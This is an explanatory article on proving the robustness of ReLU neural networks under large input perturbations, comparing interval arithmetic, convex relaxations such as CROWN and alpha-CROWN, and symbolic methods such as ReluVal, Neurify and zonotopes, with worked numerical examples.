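# Neural network verification under large input perturbations: convex relaxations and symbolic methods

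## What does it mean to verify a network over a large perturbation?

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in a region. For example, a proof might show that every image within a set distance of a given photograph gets the same label as the photograph, or that a network always advises an aircraft to hold course when the other aircraft is far away. Such proofs are in demand because a tiny change in a network's input can sharply change its output.

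Neural network verification comes from program verification, where a proof shows that a program meets a definition of what it should compute. No such definition exists for most of what networks do. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can state mathematically what recognising a cat entails, so researchers verify narrower properties that they can write down. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. Robustness gets harder to prove as the permitted changes grow.

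### The network and the property

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies values by weights, sums them and adds a constant. A ReLU step then replaces every negative result with zero and leaves positive results alone. Writing h₀ for the input x, layer k computes

z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k, and then h_k = max(0, z_k).

The last layer usually applies only its affine step and outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, and its linear pieces meet where some ReLU switches on or off.

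Take an input x of correct class y and a perturbation radius r. Local robustness is the statement that

f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other class k and every x′ with max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ r.

The condition on x′ uses the maximum norm, which lets all input values change at once, each by at most r, so the region is a box. Other norms measure the number of input values changed or the total change. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that verification work widely uses the maximum norm. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, combine the inequalities into one quantity, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in the box is above zero.

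Enlarging r only adds inputs to the box, so the smallest margin cannot increase. Each correctly classified input therefore has a critical radius, below which the property holds and above which it fails. When a verifier reaches no answer at a large radius, the property may be true but hard to prove, or it may be false.

### Verdicts, and what they are worth

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, counterexample found, or undetermined. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these as 1, −1 and 0. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can check by running the network, while a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. Many verifiers attempt a proof by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the true minimum could still be negative or well above zero, so the verdict stays undetermined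 unless the tool refines its bound or finds a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property as true or false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undetermined" is sound. Albarghouthi divides the field into complete methods, which solve a system of constraints, and approximate methods, which push whole sets of inputs through the network. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so complete tools can also return "undetermined" under a time limit. This is one reason why completion rates, the shares of tasks that tools settle, need careful reading.

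A verifier can give wrong answers even if its method is sound, because soundness is usually proved for exact real arithmetic, while computers round, and because the code can contain bugs. Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 225 test cases in which the network is robust by construction. Several verifiers reported counterexamples anyway, many of them because of numerical tolerances, for instance when the radius was 0.999 times the critical one. A separate set of non-robust cases exposed a bug that made one popular verifier report false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

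Testing cannot replace verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input vector, while the property concerns the entire set. Even for small images, that set is too large to test exhaustively. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. If each pixel may move by a single grey level, it has at least two permitted values, so the box contains at least 2^784 different images, more than 10^236. A million passing tests leave nearly all of them unchecked, and the network may violate the property in a small part of the box that no test covers.

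SobolBox, a tool entered in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, works this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it samples the region, uses an optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that the property holds if the resulting output range excludes a violation. These verdicts are unsound, according to the tool's description, because a range built from samples lies inside the true range. The organisers credited it with 204 properties proved in the main track and recorded only two incorrect results. Sampling is evidently often right where the answer can be checked, but the correct answer to most competition tasks is unknown beforehand, and one benchmark contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

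### The cost of an exact answer

In exact verification of ReLU networks, deciding whether some input violates the property is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input satisfies it is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time for all networks, and such an algorithm exists only if P = NP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated the result in *Reluplex*, alongside one of the first practical verifiers. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but didn't show that some violating input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off. Once those choices are fixed, the network is affine, and a linear program can find a violating input, or show that none exists for that pattern,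 in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in the on-or-off choices, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange show that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that it is also hard for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, provided that the depth may grow. Having few inputs therefore does not make verification easy in the worst case. These proofs use networks constructed to encode logic puzzles, though, and trained networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues, for example, found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

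### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic is the sound alternative to an exact answer that needs the least computation. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound and uses simple rules to pass these bounds through the network. The sum of the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the first minus the second is [a − d, b − c]. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. The resulting interval always contains the true range, and finding it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

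The trouble is slack. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, illustrate it with the function 3x − x for x in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes

3 × [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−3, 3] − [−1, 1] = [−4, 4].

The function 3x − x equals 2x, so its true range for x in [−1, 1] is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic's lower bound of −4 would require x to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. The method allows this because, once it replaces 3x with [−3, 3], it no longer tracks that both terms depend on the same x. This loss of information is called the dependency problem. It occurs throughout a network because neurons in the first layer generally share inputs, and every later layer adds and subtracts values computed from those inputs.

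Two methods tighten the bound in this example. The first is to split the region into pieces. The rules give [−3, 1] on [−1, 0] and [−1, 3] on [0, 1], and the union, [−3, 3], is tighter than before. The second is to keep x as a symbol, simplify 3x − x to 2x, and only then concretise, which means replacing the expression with the smallest and largest numbers it can take. This gives the exact answer because every step in the example is linear.

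Over [−r, r], interval arithmetic gives [−4r, 4r], but the true range is [−2r, 2r], so the slack on each side is 2r and grows with the radius. In a network, this slack causes further error at the next ReLU.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose that the input to a ReLU lies between l and u throughout the region. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single linear function describes it. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that U unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^U on-or-off patterns, and that an exact method that separates the patterns may have to check them all. Each neuron that tighter bounds prove stable halves that maximum.

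A larger region makes more neurons unstable and never makes an unstable one stable, because a neuron's true range over a larger box contains its range over a smaller one. Only first-layer neurons have a simple formula for the exact radius at which they become unstable. Over a box of radius r around x, the value w·x + b changes by at most r(|w₁| + … + |w_n|), so the neuron becomes unstable once r exceeds |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |w_n|). One neuron in Paulsen and Wang's running example computes 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ before its ReLU. At the point (1, 0) its value is 1.9 and its absolute weights sum to 3.8, so it is stable up to r = 0.5 and unstable beyond.

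Loose bounds can make a verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable. Suppose a neuron receives the input 3x − x + 3, with x in [−1, 1]. The true range of this input is [1, 5], so the neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 7], and a verifier with only those bounds must treat the neuron as unstable, which loosens the bounds on later neurons.

The number of unstable neurons is still an imperfect measure of difficulty. Troxell and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons affected how often verifiers timed out when the margin was sensitive to many input directions, but had little effect when it was sensitive to only a few.

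### When a perturbation is large

Whether a perturbation radius r is large depends on the input scale and, just as much, on how many inputs vary. A radius of 8 on pixels numbered 0 to 255 is the same perturbation as 8/255, about 0.031, on pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every weight of a first-layer neuron has magnitude 0.05, moving 784 inputs by r can shift the neuron's pre-activation by as much as 39.2r, while moving five inputs can shift it by at most 0.25r.

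This is why perturbations that look tiny can be hard to verify. Changing every MNIST pixel by up to three grey levels is hardly visible, at 1.2 per cent of the scale in each direction, but it moves 784 inputs at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each, a common choice is 8/255, or 3.1 per cent in each direction. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified are at the other extreme, with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. They are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property is that the network always reports no conflict when the intruder is sufficiently far away. The region for this property covers wide ranges of the inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter, but with only five inputs, it is practical for a verifier to split the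 region into pieces.

The network and its training can affect the difficulty of verification more than the radius does, so a radius at which one network is easy to verify may be too large to verify for another of the same size. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each trained to be provably robust at its own radius. With 1,000 seconds per image, the competition's winning verifier timed out on 658 of 10,000 images at 2/255 but only 134 at 8/255. However, the network trained for 8/255 classified only 57 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the one trained for 2/255, and the verifier proved robustness for far fewer images.

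A perturbation can also be too large for robustness to be worth proving. Meng and colleagues warn that we learn little about real robustness from a negligible perturbation, and that a very strong one can change the input so much that a new label is reasonable. At r = 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1, the box around every possible image contains the uniform mid-grey image, so no classifier can be robust at two images of different classes.

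### Why "convex" and "symbolic" overlap

Two families of techniques can give tighter bounds than intervals. Convex relaxations enclose each nonlinear step in a simple convex shape, such as the area between two straight lines. Symbolic methods carry variables through the network so that repeated occurrences of the same variable can cancel, as in 3x − x. A verifier can combine the two, because how it encloses a nonlinearity is a separate choice from which dependencies it keeps.

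A pair of ReLUs with a shared input, a pattern that Troxell and colleagues use to strain verifiers, makes the point in miniature. Let s lie in [−1, 1] and consider

d = max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s).

The true range of d is [0, 0.5], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1.5]. Keeping s as a symbol does not help by itself, because neither ReLU is linear in s. The verifier can, however, enclose each ReLU between two lines. The first ReLU lies between 0.5(s + 0.5) and 0.75(s + 1), and the second between 0.75s and 0.5(s + 1). If the verifier subtracts these lines while s is still a symbol, the s terms cancel and d lies in [−0.25, 0.75]. Turning the lines into numbers before subtracting prevents this cancellation, and the result is no tighter than plain intervals.

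Most tools combine convex relaxation with symbolic methods, even if their names emphasise only one. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the verifier Neurify, calls its method "symbolic linear relaxation", and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as symbolic interval propagation with a triangular convex enclosure at each ReLU. Paulsen and Wang's NeuroDiff, which bounds the difference between two similar networks, adds new convex enclosures and new symbolic variables to a design that already represented the inputs symbolically. When an improvement is credited to "convex" or "symbolic" techniques, the experiment has therefore measured the effect of adding them to a particular baseline, and the result depends on how much of both that baseline already had.

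## How do convex relaxations bound a network's output?

A convex relaxation replaces each unstable neuron with a convex set containing every input-output pair that the neuron can produce. The verifier then computes a lower bound on the margin over these sets. The sets also contain pairs that no input produces, so the bound can be lower than the true minimum. The sets grow with the perturbation radius.

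### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Take a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and whose output is h = max(0, z). On a graph of h against z, its possible values form two line segments: a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). A convex set that contains the two outer ends must also contain the straight line between them. The smallest convex set around the graph is therefore the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

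h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Relaxations that treat several neurons together can be tighter.

The triangle has a base of length |l| along the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. The vertical gap between its upper edge and the ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l) when z is negative and −l(u − z)/(u − l) when z is positive. The first expression increases with z and the second decreases, so the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). If l = −r and u = r, the area is r²/2 and the largest gap is r/2. Doubling r therefore doubles the largest error at the neuron and quadruples the area.

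Most neurons have ranges that are not centred on zero. Suppose z equals c for the unperturbed input and can move by t in either direction. The largest gap is then (t² − c²)/(2t). This is zero at t = |c|, where the neuron becomes unstable, and approaches t/2 as t grows. A neuron that has just become unstable therefore adds almost no error, but its triangle grows as the radius increases.

### One linear program for the whole network

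A verifier can combine the triangles in a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variables are the inputs and each neuron's values z before its ReLU and h after it. The constraints are the input box, the affine equation of each layer, the exact linear function of each stable neuron and the three inequalities of each unstable one. The verifier solves one program per rival class, minimising the correct class's score minus the rival's. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum. If all the programs' minima are positive, the network is robust.

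The triangles need values for l and u before the program can run. Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, then tightens them by using the program to minimise and maximise each neuron's value in turn. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which give tighter bounds again, so the process can be repeated for several rounds. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron.

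Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured what this effort gains. They solved the programs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with a 2018 method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which bounds the same relaxation without a solver and needs far less computation. On one test network, an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear programs failed to certify 26 per cent of the test images at a radius of 0.02 (with pixels between 0 and 1), and Wong and Kolter's method failed on 35 per cent. The failure rates were 66 and 76 per cent at 0.03, and 98 and 99 per cent at 0.05. An attack produced actual errors on only 10, 20 and 53 per cent of the images at these radii. The linear programs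 did better at all three radii, but only slightly at the largest, where both methods failed on nearly every image.

### Substituting lines back to the input

The less computationally intensive way to use a relaxation is to keep one lower line and one upper line per neuron and substitute them into the output expression until only the inputs remain. Two well-known methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, do this, and they compute essentially the same bounds for ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly.

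These methods allow each neuron only one lower line, but the triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so they have to drop one or replace both with a line in between. Singh and colleagues use a single lower line because the number of constraints could otherwise grow exponentially. If an expression adds n unstable neurons with two lower lines each, there are up to 2^n ways to combine the lines. A linear program avoids this choice by keeping all the constraints and letting the solver find which ones matter. *GEAR* (2026), a paper on general nonlinear optimisation, draws the same contrast.

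The backward pass finds a lower bound on the margin, starting from the last layer. The margin is a weighted sum a₁h₁ + … + a_n h_n + d, where the h_j are the outputs of the last hidden layer and each a_j is the correct class's weight on h_j minus the rival's.

1. Replace each h_j with a line in z_j. If a_j is positive, use the lower line, because a smaller h_j makes the sum smaller. If a_j is negative, use the upper line, because a larger h_j makes the sum smaller. A stable neuron has only one line, and it is exact.
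2. Replace each z_j with its affine expression in the outputs of the layer below, and collect the terms. Several neurons usually depend on the same earlier value, and at this point their contributions add up or cancel.
3. Repeat both steps for each earlier layer. The signs can change on the way, so choose the lines afresh in every layer. The result is an inequality in the inputs alone: margin ≥ g₁x₁ + … + g_n x_n + e.
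4. Concretise. Over a box of radius r around x⁰, the smallest value of the right-hand side is g·x⁰ + e − r(|g₁| + … + |g_n|). It occurs at the corner where each input moves by r against the sign of its coefficient.

An upper bound works the same way with the lines swapped. To draw the lines for an unstable neuron, the verifier first needs that neuron's l and u. It computes them by treating each neuron as if it were an output, starting from the first layer. The full method therefore runs many backward passes, ending with the one for the margin.

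Singh and colleagues illustrate the cancellation in step 2 with a small network. Two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs. Each output is at most 2, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 4. The upper lines are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2.

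The coefficients in the step 4 formula depend on r, since a wider box changes l and u and hence the lines, so the bound does not fall linearly as r grows, even though the formula appears linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the largest radius they can certify, rerunning the whole procedure at each trial radius.

In the final expression, each input can lower the bound by up to r|g_i|. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such contributions from CROWN to explain classifications. It searches for a large set of pixels whose combined worst-case contribution cannot change the classification. The remaining pixels then guarantee the classification even if all the pixels in the set vary at once.

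### Choosing the lower line

The upper line is always the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be h = αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, because these lines all stay on or below the ReLU. Fast-Lin, the earlier method that CROWN extends, sets α to the upper line's slope, u/(u − l). This makes the two lines parallel, as in the zonotope methods of the next section, and the area between them is |l|u, twice the triangle's.

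CROWN and DeepPoly instead choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lines. The area for slope α is

(u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u)/2.

The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at either α = 0 or α = 1. The verifier takes α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, meaning the neuron is mostly on, and α = 0 if |l| is larger. If l = −r and u = r, both slopes give an area of r².

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used the rule to certify radii that were on average 21 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26 per cent larger on a CIFAR-10 network, in less than three times the computing time. But minimizing the area doesn't guarantee the tightest bound on the output, because the rule considers each neuron on its own and ignores what the rest of the expression will cancel.

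### Two neurons at two radii

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the difference. Let the unperturbed input be (0, 0), and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and margin = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) + 1.1.

At r = 0.25, z₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first neuron is stable. The second has z₂ in [−0.5, 0.5] and is unstable. Interval arithmetic takes the smallest first output and the largest second output, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.1. In the backward pass, the second neuron has a negative coefficient, so its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 0.25, replaces it. Substituting for z₁ and z₂ gives

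margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.85,

and the smallest value over the box is 1.85 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.35. The true minimum is 1.6. The missing 0.25 is the triangle's largest gap, because the worst corner of the box, (−0.25, −0.25), has z₂ = 0.

At r = 0.75, z₁ lies in [−0.5, 2.5] and z₂ in [−1.5, 1.5], so both neurons are unstable. The first has a positive coefficient and needs a lower line, αz₁. The second has the upper line 0.5z₂ + 0.75. The backward pass gives

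margin ≥ (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂ + α + 0.35.

The area rule selects α = 1 because 2.5 is larger than 0.5. The bound is then 1.35 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.15, and the proof fails. With α = 0.5, x₁ disappears and the bound becomes 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so the proof succeeds. Fast-Lin's parallel slope of 5/6 gives about −0.07, which also fails but is tighter than the area rule's bound, even though the area rule's relaxation has the smaller area.

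| Bound on the margin | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | Radius where the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.10 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| One backward pass, area rule | 1.35 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| Backward pass, best slope | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Linear program | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| True minimum | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

All the methods prove the property at the small radius, but only the linear program and the linear bound with the best slope prove it at the larger one. The area rule becomes looser than interval arithmetic once r exceeds 1, so a linear bound with a badly chosen slope can be worse than intervals.

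The linear program reaches its minimum of 0.1 at the input (−0.25, −0.75), where z₂ = 0.5. The triangle allows the second neuron to output 1 there, but the real neuron outputs 0.5. Running the network on that input gives a margin of 0.6, so the input is not a counterexample.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, attribute this sort of slack to the boxes over which verifiers construct the lines. In the example, the box for the two neurons includes the pair z₁ = −0.5, z₂ = 1.5. No input produces this pair, because z₁ is −0.5 only when both inputs are −0.75, and then z₂ is 0. The possible pairs fill a diamond with half the area of the box. The mismatch can be far worse for perturbations that limit the Euclidean distance, the case Chiu and colleagues study, because the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball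 are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for n = 784.

### Optimising the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly compute their bounds once, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that more running time does not improve them. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed this limit by treating the slopes as variables, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. Each unstable neuron gets its own slope. The verifier starts from the slopes of the area rule, runs the backward pass, and computes how a small change in each slope would affect the final lower bound. It then moves every slope in the direction that raises the bound, clips any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint, and repeats.

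In the two-neuron example at r = 0.75, the search starts at α = 1. Lowering α by 0.1 reduces the constant by 0.1, but it also reduces both input coefficients by 0.1, so the most the input terms can subtract over the box falls by 0.15. The bound therefore rises by 0.05, and it keeps rising until α = 0.5. Below that, the coefficient of x₁ is negative and its magnitude grows as fast as the coefficient of x₂ shrinks, so nothing offsets the smaller constant and the bound falls.

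Every slope in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. Gradient ascent is therefore safe to use in a proof, even though it may not find the best slopes.

If l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with those values, as in the table. Salman and colleagues had shown that this is because the slopes act as the variables in the linear program's dual, an equivalent problem that approaches the same optimum from below. But alpha-CROWN can do better than that linear program, because the bounds l and u in later layers come from their own backward passes and so depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Adjusting those slopes can shrink the later triangles at the same time as it improves the final bound. A linear program cannot do this, because treating l and u as variables would make the constraint h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) nonlinear.

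Xu and colleagues plot this for an example. With slopes from a quick rule, the backward pass gives a much looser bound than a linear program that uses the same l and u. After some gradient steps, its bound is tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program with the improved l and u then gives a slightly tighter bound still. A linear program's result depends as much on l and u as on the relaxation, so anyone comparing the two methods needs to state where l and u came from. This effect doesn't occur in the two-neuron example, because it has only one hidden layer and the bounds there are already exact.

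### What each bound costs

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the number of operations in interval arithmetic grows as mn². Zhang and colleagues report that it grows as m²n³ for CROWN. CROWN needs more operations because each neuron requires its own backward pass through all the layers before it. With five layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN takes several thousand times as many operations as interval arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies this kind of backward pass, called back-substitution, as the main bottleneck in DeepPoly.

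| Method | Work | Choice of lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | About two runs of the network | None, since no lines are kept |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | One backward pass per neuron bound | Fixed by the area rule |
| Alpha-CROWN | Repeated backward passes, plus gradients | Optimised for the final bound |
| Linear program | One program per rival class, plus two per neuron to tighten all bounds | Both lower edges kept |

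The backward pass is more practical than the operation counts suggest, because it consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors run in parallel. General linear-programming solvers benefit much less from such hardware. In 2018 CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons. In 2020 Xu and colleagues reported that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor could be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program. Chiu and colleagues now say bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons. How many gradient steps are worthwhile depends on the task. In the example above, they gain nothing at r = 0.25 but determine the verdict at r = 0.75.

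The strongest tools still rely on these bounds. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, builds on CROWN and alpha-CROWN, according to Ladner and colleagues. It optimises the bounds of the intermediate layers and the output together. If these bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, using an extension called beta-CROWN. For smaller networks, it can also pass the intermediate bounds to an exact mixed-integer solver.

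## What do symbolic methods keep track of?

Symbolic methods keep some of the dependencies between values that interval arithmetic discards. In work on neural network verification, the word "symbolic" has three meanings:

- Bounds written in the input variables. The verifier bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, such as 2x₁ + 3x₂. ReluVal and Neurify do this.
- New variables for hidden neurons. When the verifier reaches an unstable ReLU, it adds a variable for the error of its approximation, or for the neuron's output, and carries it through later layers. Zonotope methods such as DeepZ do this.
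- Logical constraint solving. A solver such as Reluplex treats the network and the property as one formula and searches its on-or-off cases for a violation.

The first two are ways of computing bounds, and they differ in which cancellations they allow.

### Bounds written in the inputs

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which keeps a lower and an upper equation for each neuron, both linear in the inputs. When ReluVal computes a weighted sum, it chooses between each neuron's two equations by the sign of that neuron's weight, as in the backward pass.

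Their toy network has two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and two hidden neurons that compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first minus the second, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which doesn't prove the property because the upper bound exceeds 20. Both hidden neurons are positive throughout the input region, so their ReLUs leave the values unchanged, and the symbolic output is x + 2y. Its range is [6, 16], which is exact and proves the property.

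The equations survive only as long as the ReLUs are stable. ReluVal concretises each neuron's equations and then applies one of three rules:

1. If the upper equation is never positive, the neuron is off, and both equations become 0.
2. If the lower equation is never negative, the neuron is on, and both equations pass through unchanged.
3. Otherwise the neuron may be unstable, and the lower equation becomes the constant 0. The upper equation passes through if it is never negative. If it can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value.

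In the first hidden layer, the lower and upper equations are identical, so the method always replaces both with constants when a neuron is unstable. For example, a neuron with input x in [−r, r] becomes the interval [0, r], which no longer refers to x, so later layers cannot cancel it against other terms in x. Deeper in the network the two equations can differ, so an unstable neuron sometimes keeps its upper equation.

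Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67 per cent compared with plain intervals. They warn that wide input ranges cause many concretisations, which can leave the bounds too loose to prove anything. When that happens, their tool, ReluVal, bisects the input region and tries again. With this refinement, it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It also proved robustness for 39.4 per cent of 5,000 MNIST images at p = 5, on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons.

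### Keeping the inputs in an unstable neuron's bounds

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, keeps linear equations even when a neuron is unstable. If the neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], Neurify bounds its output between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Both bounds are linear functions of the inputs because z is. Each line's largest error is the triangle's largest gap, −lu/(u − l), while ReluVal's constant upper bound can be wrong by u. For l = −r and u = r, the error falls from r to r/2. It falls much further when a neuron is only just unstable, for example from 1 to about 0.09 when l = −0.1 and u = 1. In deeper layers, where a neuron's two equations have different ranges, Neurify computes a slope for each, so the lines need not be parallel.

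According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, this relaxation removes on average 59.64 per cent more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. Neurify was about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, but part of that speedup comes from splitting hard problems into cases differently.

Neurify's two equations for a neuron preserve its link to the inputs, but they do not record where the neuron's value lies between its lower and upper linear bounds. If a later layer uses the neuron twice, the verifier can use the upper bound in one term and the lower bound in the other.

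### A variable for each ReLU's error

Zonotope methods solve this problem by giving the position between the lines a name. A zonotope writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared variables:

z = c + a₁e₁ + … + a_m e_m, with each e_i between −1 and 1.

At the input layer, pixel i is x_i + r·e_i, where e_i lies between −1 and 1, so an MNIST image needs 784 variables. An affine layer multiplies the centres and coefficients by its weights, and this step is exact. The verifier bounds a neuron z = c + a₁e₁ + … + a_m e_m by computing c ± (|a₁| + … + |a_m|). Two neurons that contain the same e_i depend on each other. If the network subtracts one from the other, their e_i terms cancel fully when the coefficients are equal, and partly when they differ but have the same sign.

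The ReLU step that most later work uses comes from DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented in 2018. Stable neurons are again exact. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], DeepZ sets

h = λz + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The variable e_new is fresh, meaning no other neuron has used it. As it runs from −1 to 1, h moves from λz to λz + 2μ, which are Neurify's lower and upper lines. The lines must be parallel because the term μ·e_new has the same range for every z.

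Singh and colleagues chose the slope λ to minimise the area between the lines. For slopes below u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For slopes above it, the area is λ|l|(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l). Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would account for how neurons interact, but Singh and colleagues found that too computationally demanding.

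A zonotope still loses information because it treats e_new as independent of z, although z determines it. The correct value of e_new is 1 when z is at either end of its range and −1 when z is 0. The zonotope also allows z = l with e_new = −1, which gives the impossible negative output λl.

DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounding the ends outwards, so its proofs hold for floating-point arithmetic. ReluVal rounds its bounds outwards too. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples from Reluplex were false because of rounding.

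### The same cancellation under each method

A small example shows what each method preserves. Let x lie in [−r, r] and let h = max(0, x). Two neurons in the next layer compute 2h and h, and the output is the first minus the second. Both neurons also have biases large enough to keep them active under every method, but the output layer cancels these biases, so we omit them from the arithmetic. The output equals h, and its true range is [0, r].

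Interval arithmetic keeps only the range [0, r] for h, so it computes [0, 2r] − [0, r] = [−r, 2r]. ReluVal gets the same result because it concretises h at the first ReLU.

With forward parallel lines, h lies between x/2 and x/2 + r/2, so 2h lies between x and x + r. The lower bound on the output is x − (x/2 + r/2) = x/2 − r/2, which is lowest at x = −r, where it equals −r. The upper bound is x + r − x/2 = x/2 + r, which is highest at x = r, where it equals 1.5r. The terms in x partly cancel, but the lower bound still uses the lower line for h in one neuron and the upper line in the other.

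A fresh variable prevents that. With x = r·e₁, the zonotope has

h = (r/2)e₁ + r/4 + (r/4)e₂.

The neuron 2h has twice these coefficients, so subtracting h from it leaves h, with one copy of the error term. The range is r/4 ± 3r/4, or [−r/2, r]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end pairs x = −r with e₂ = −1, the impossible combination described above.

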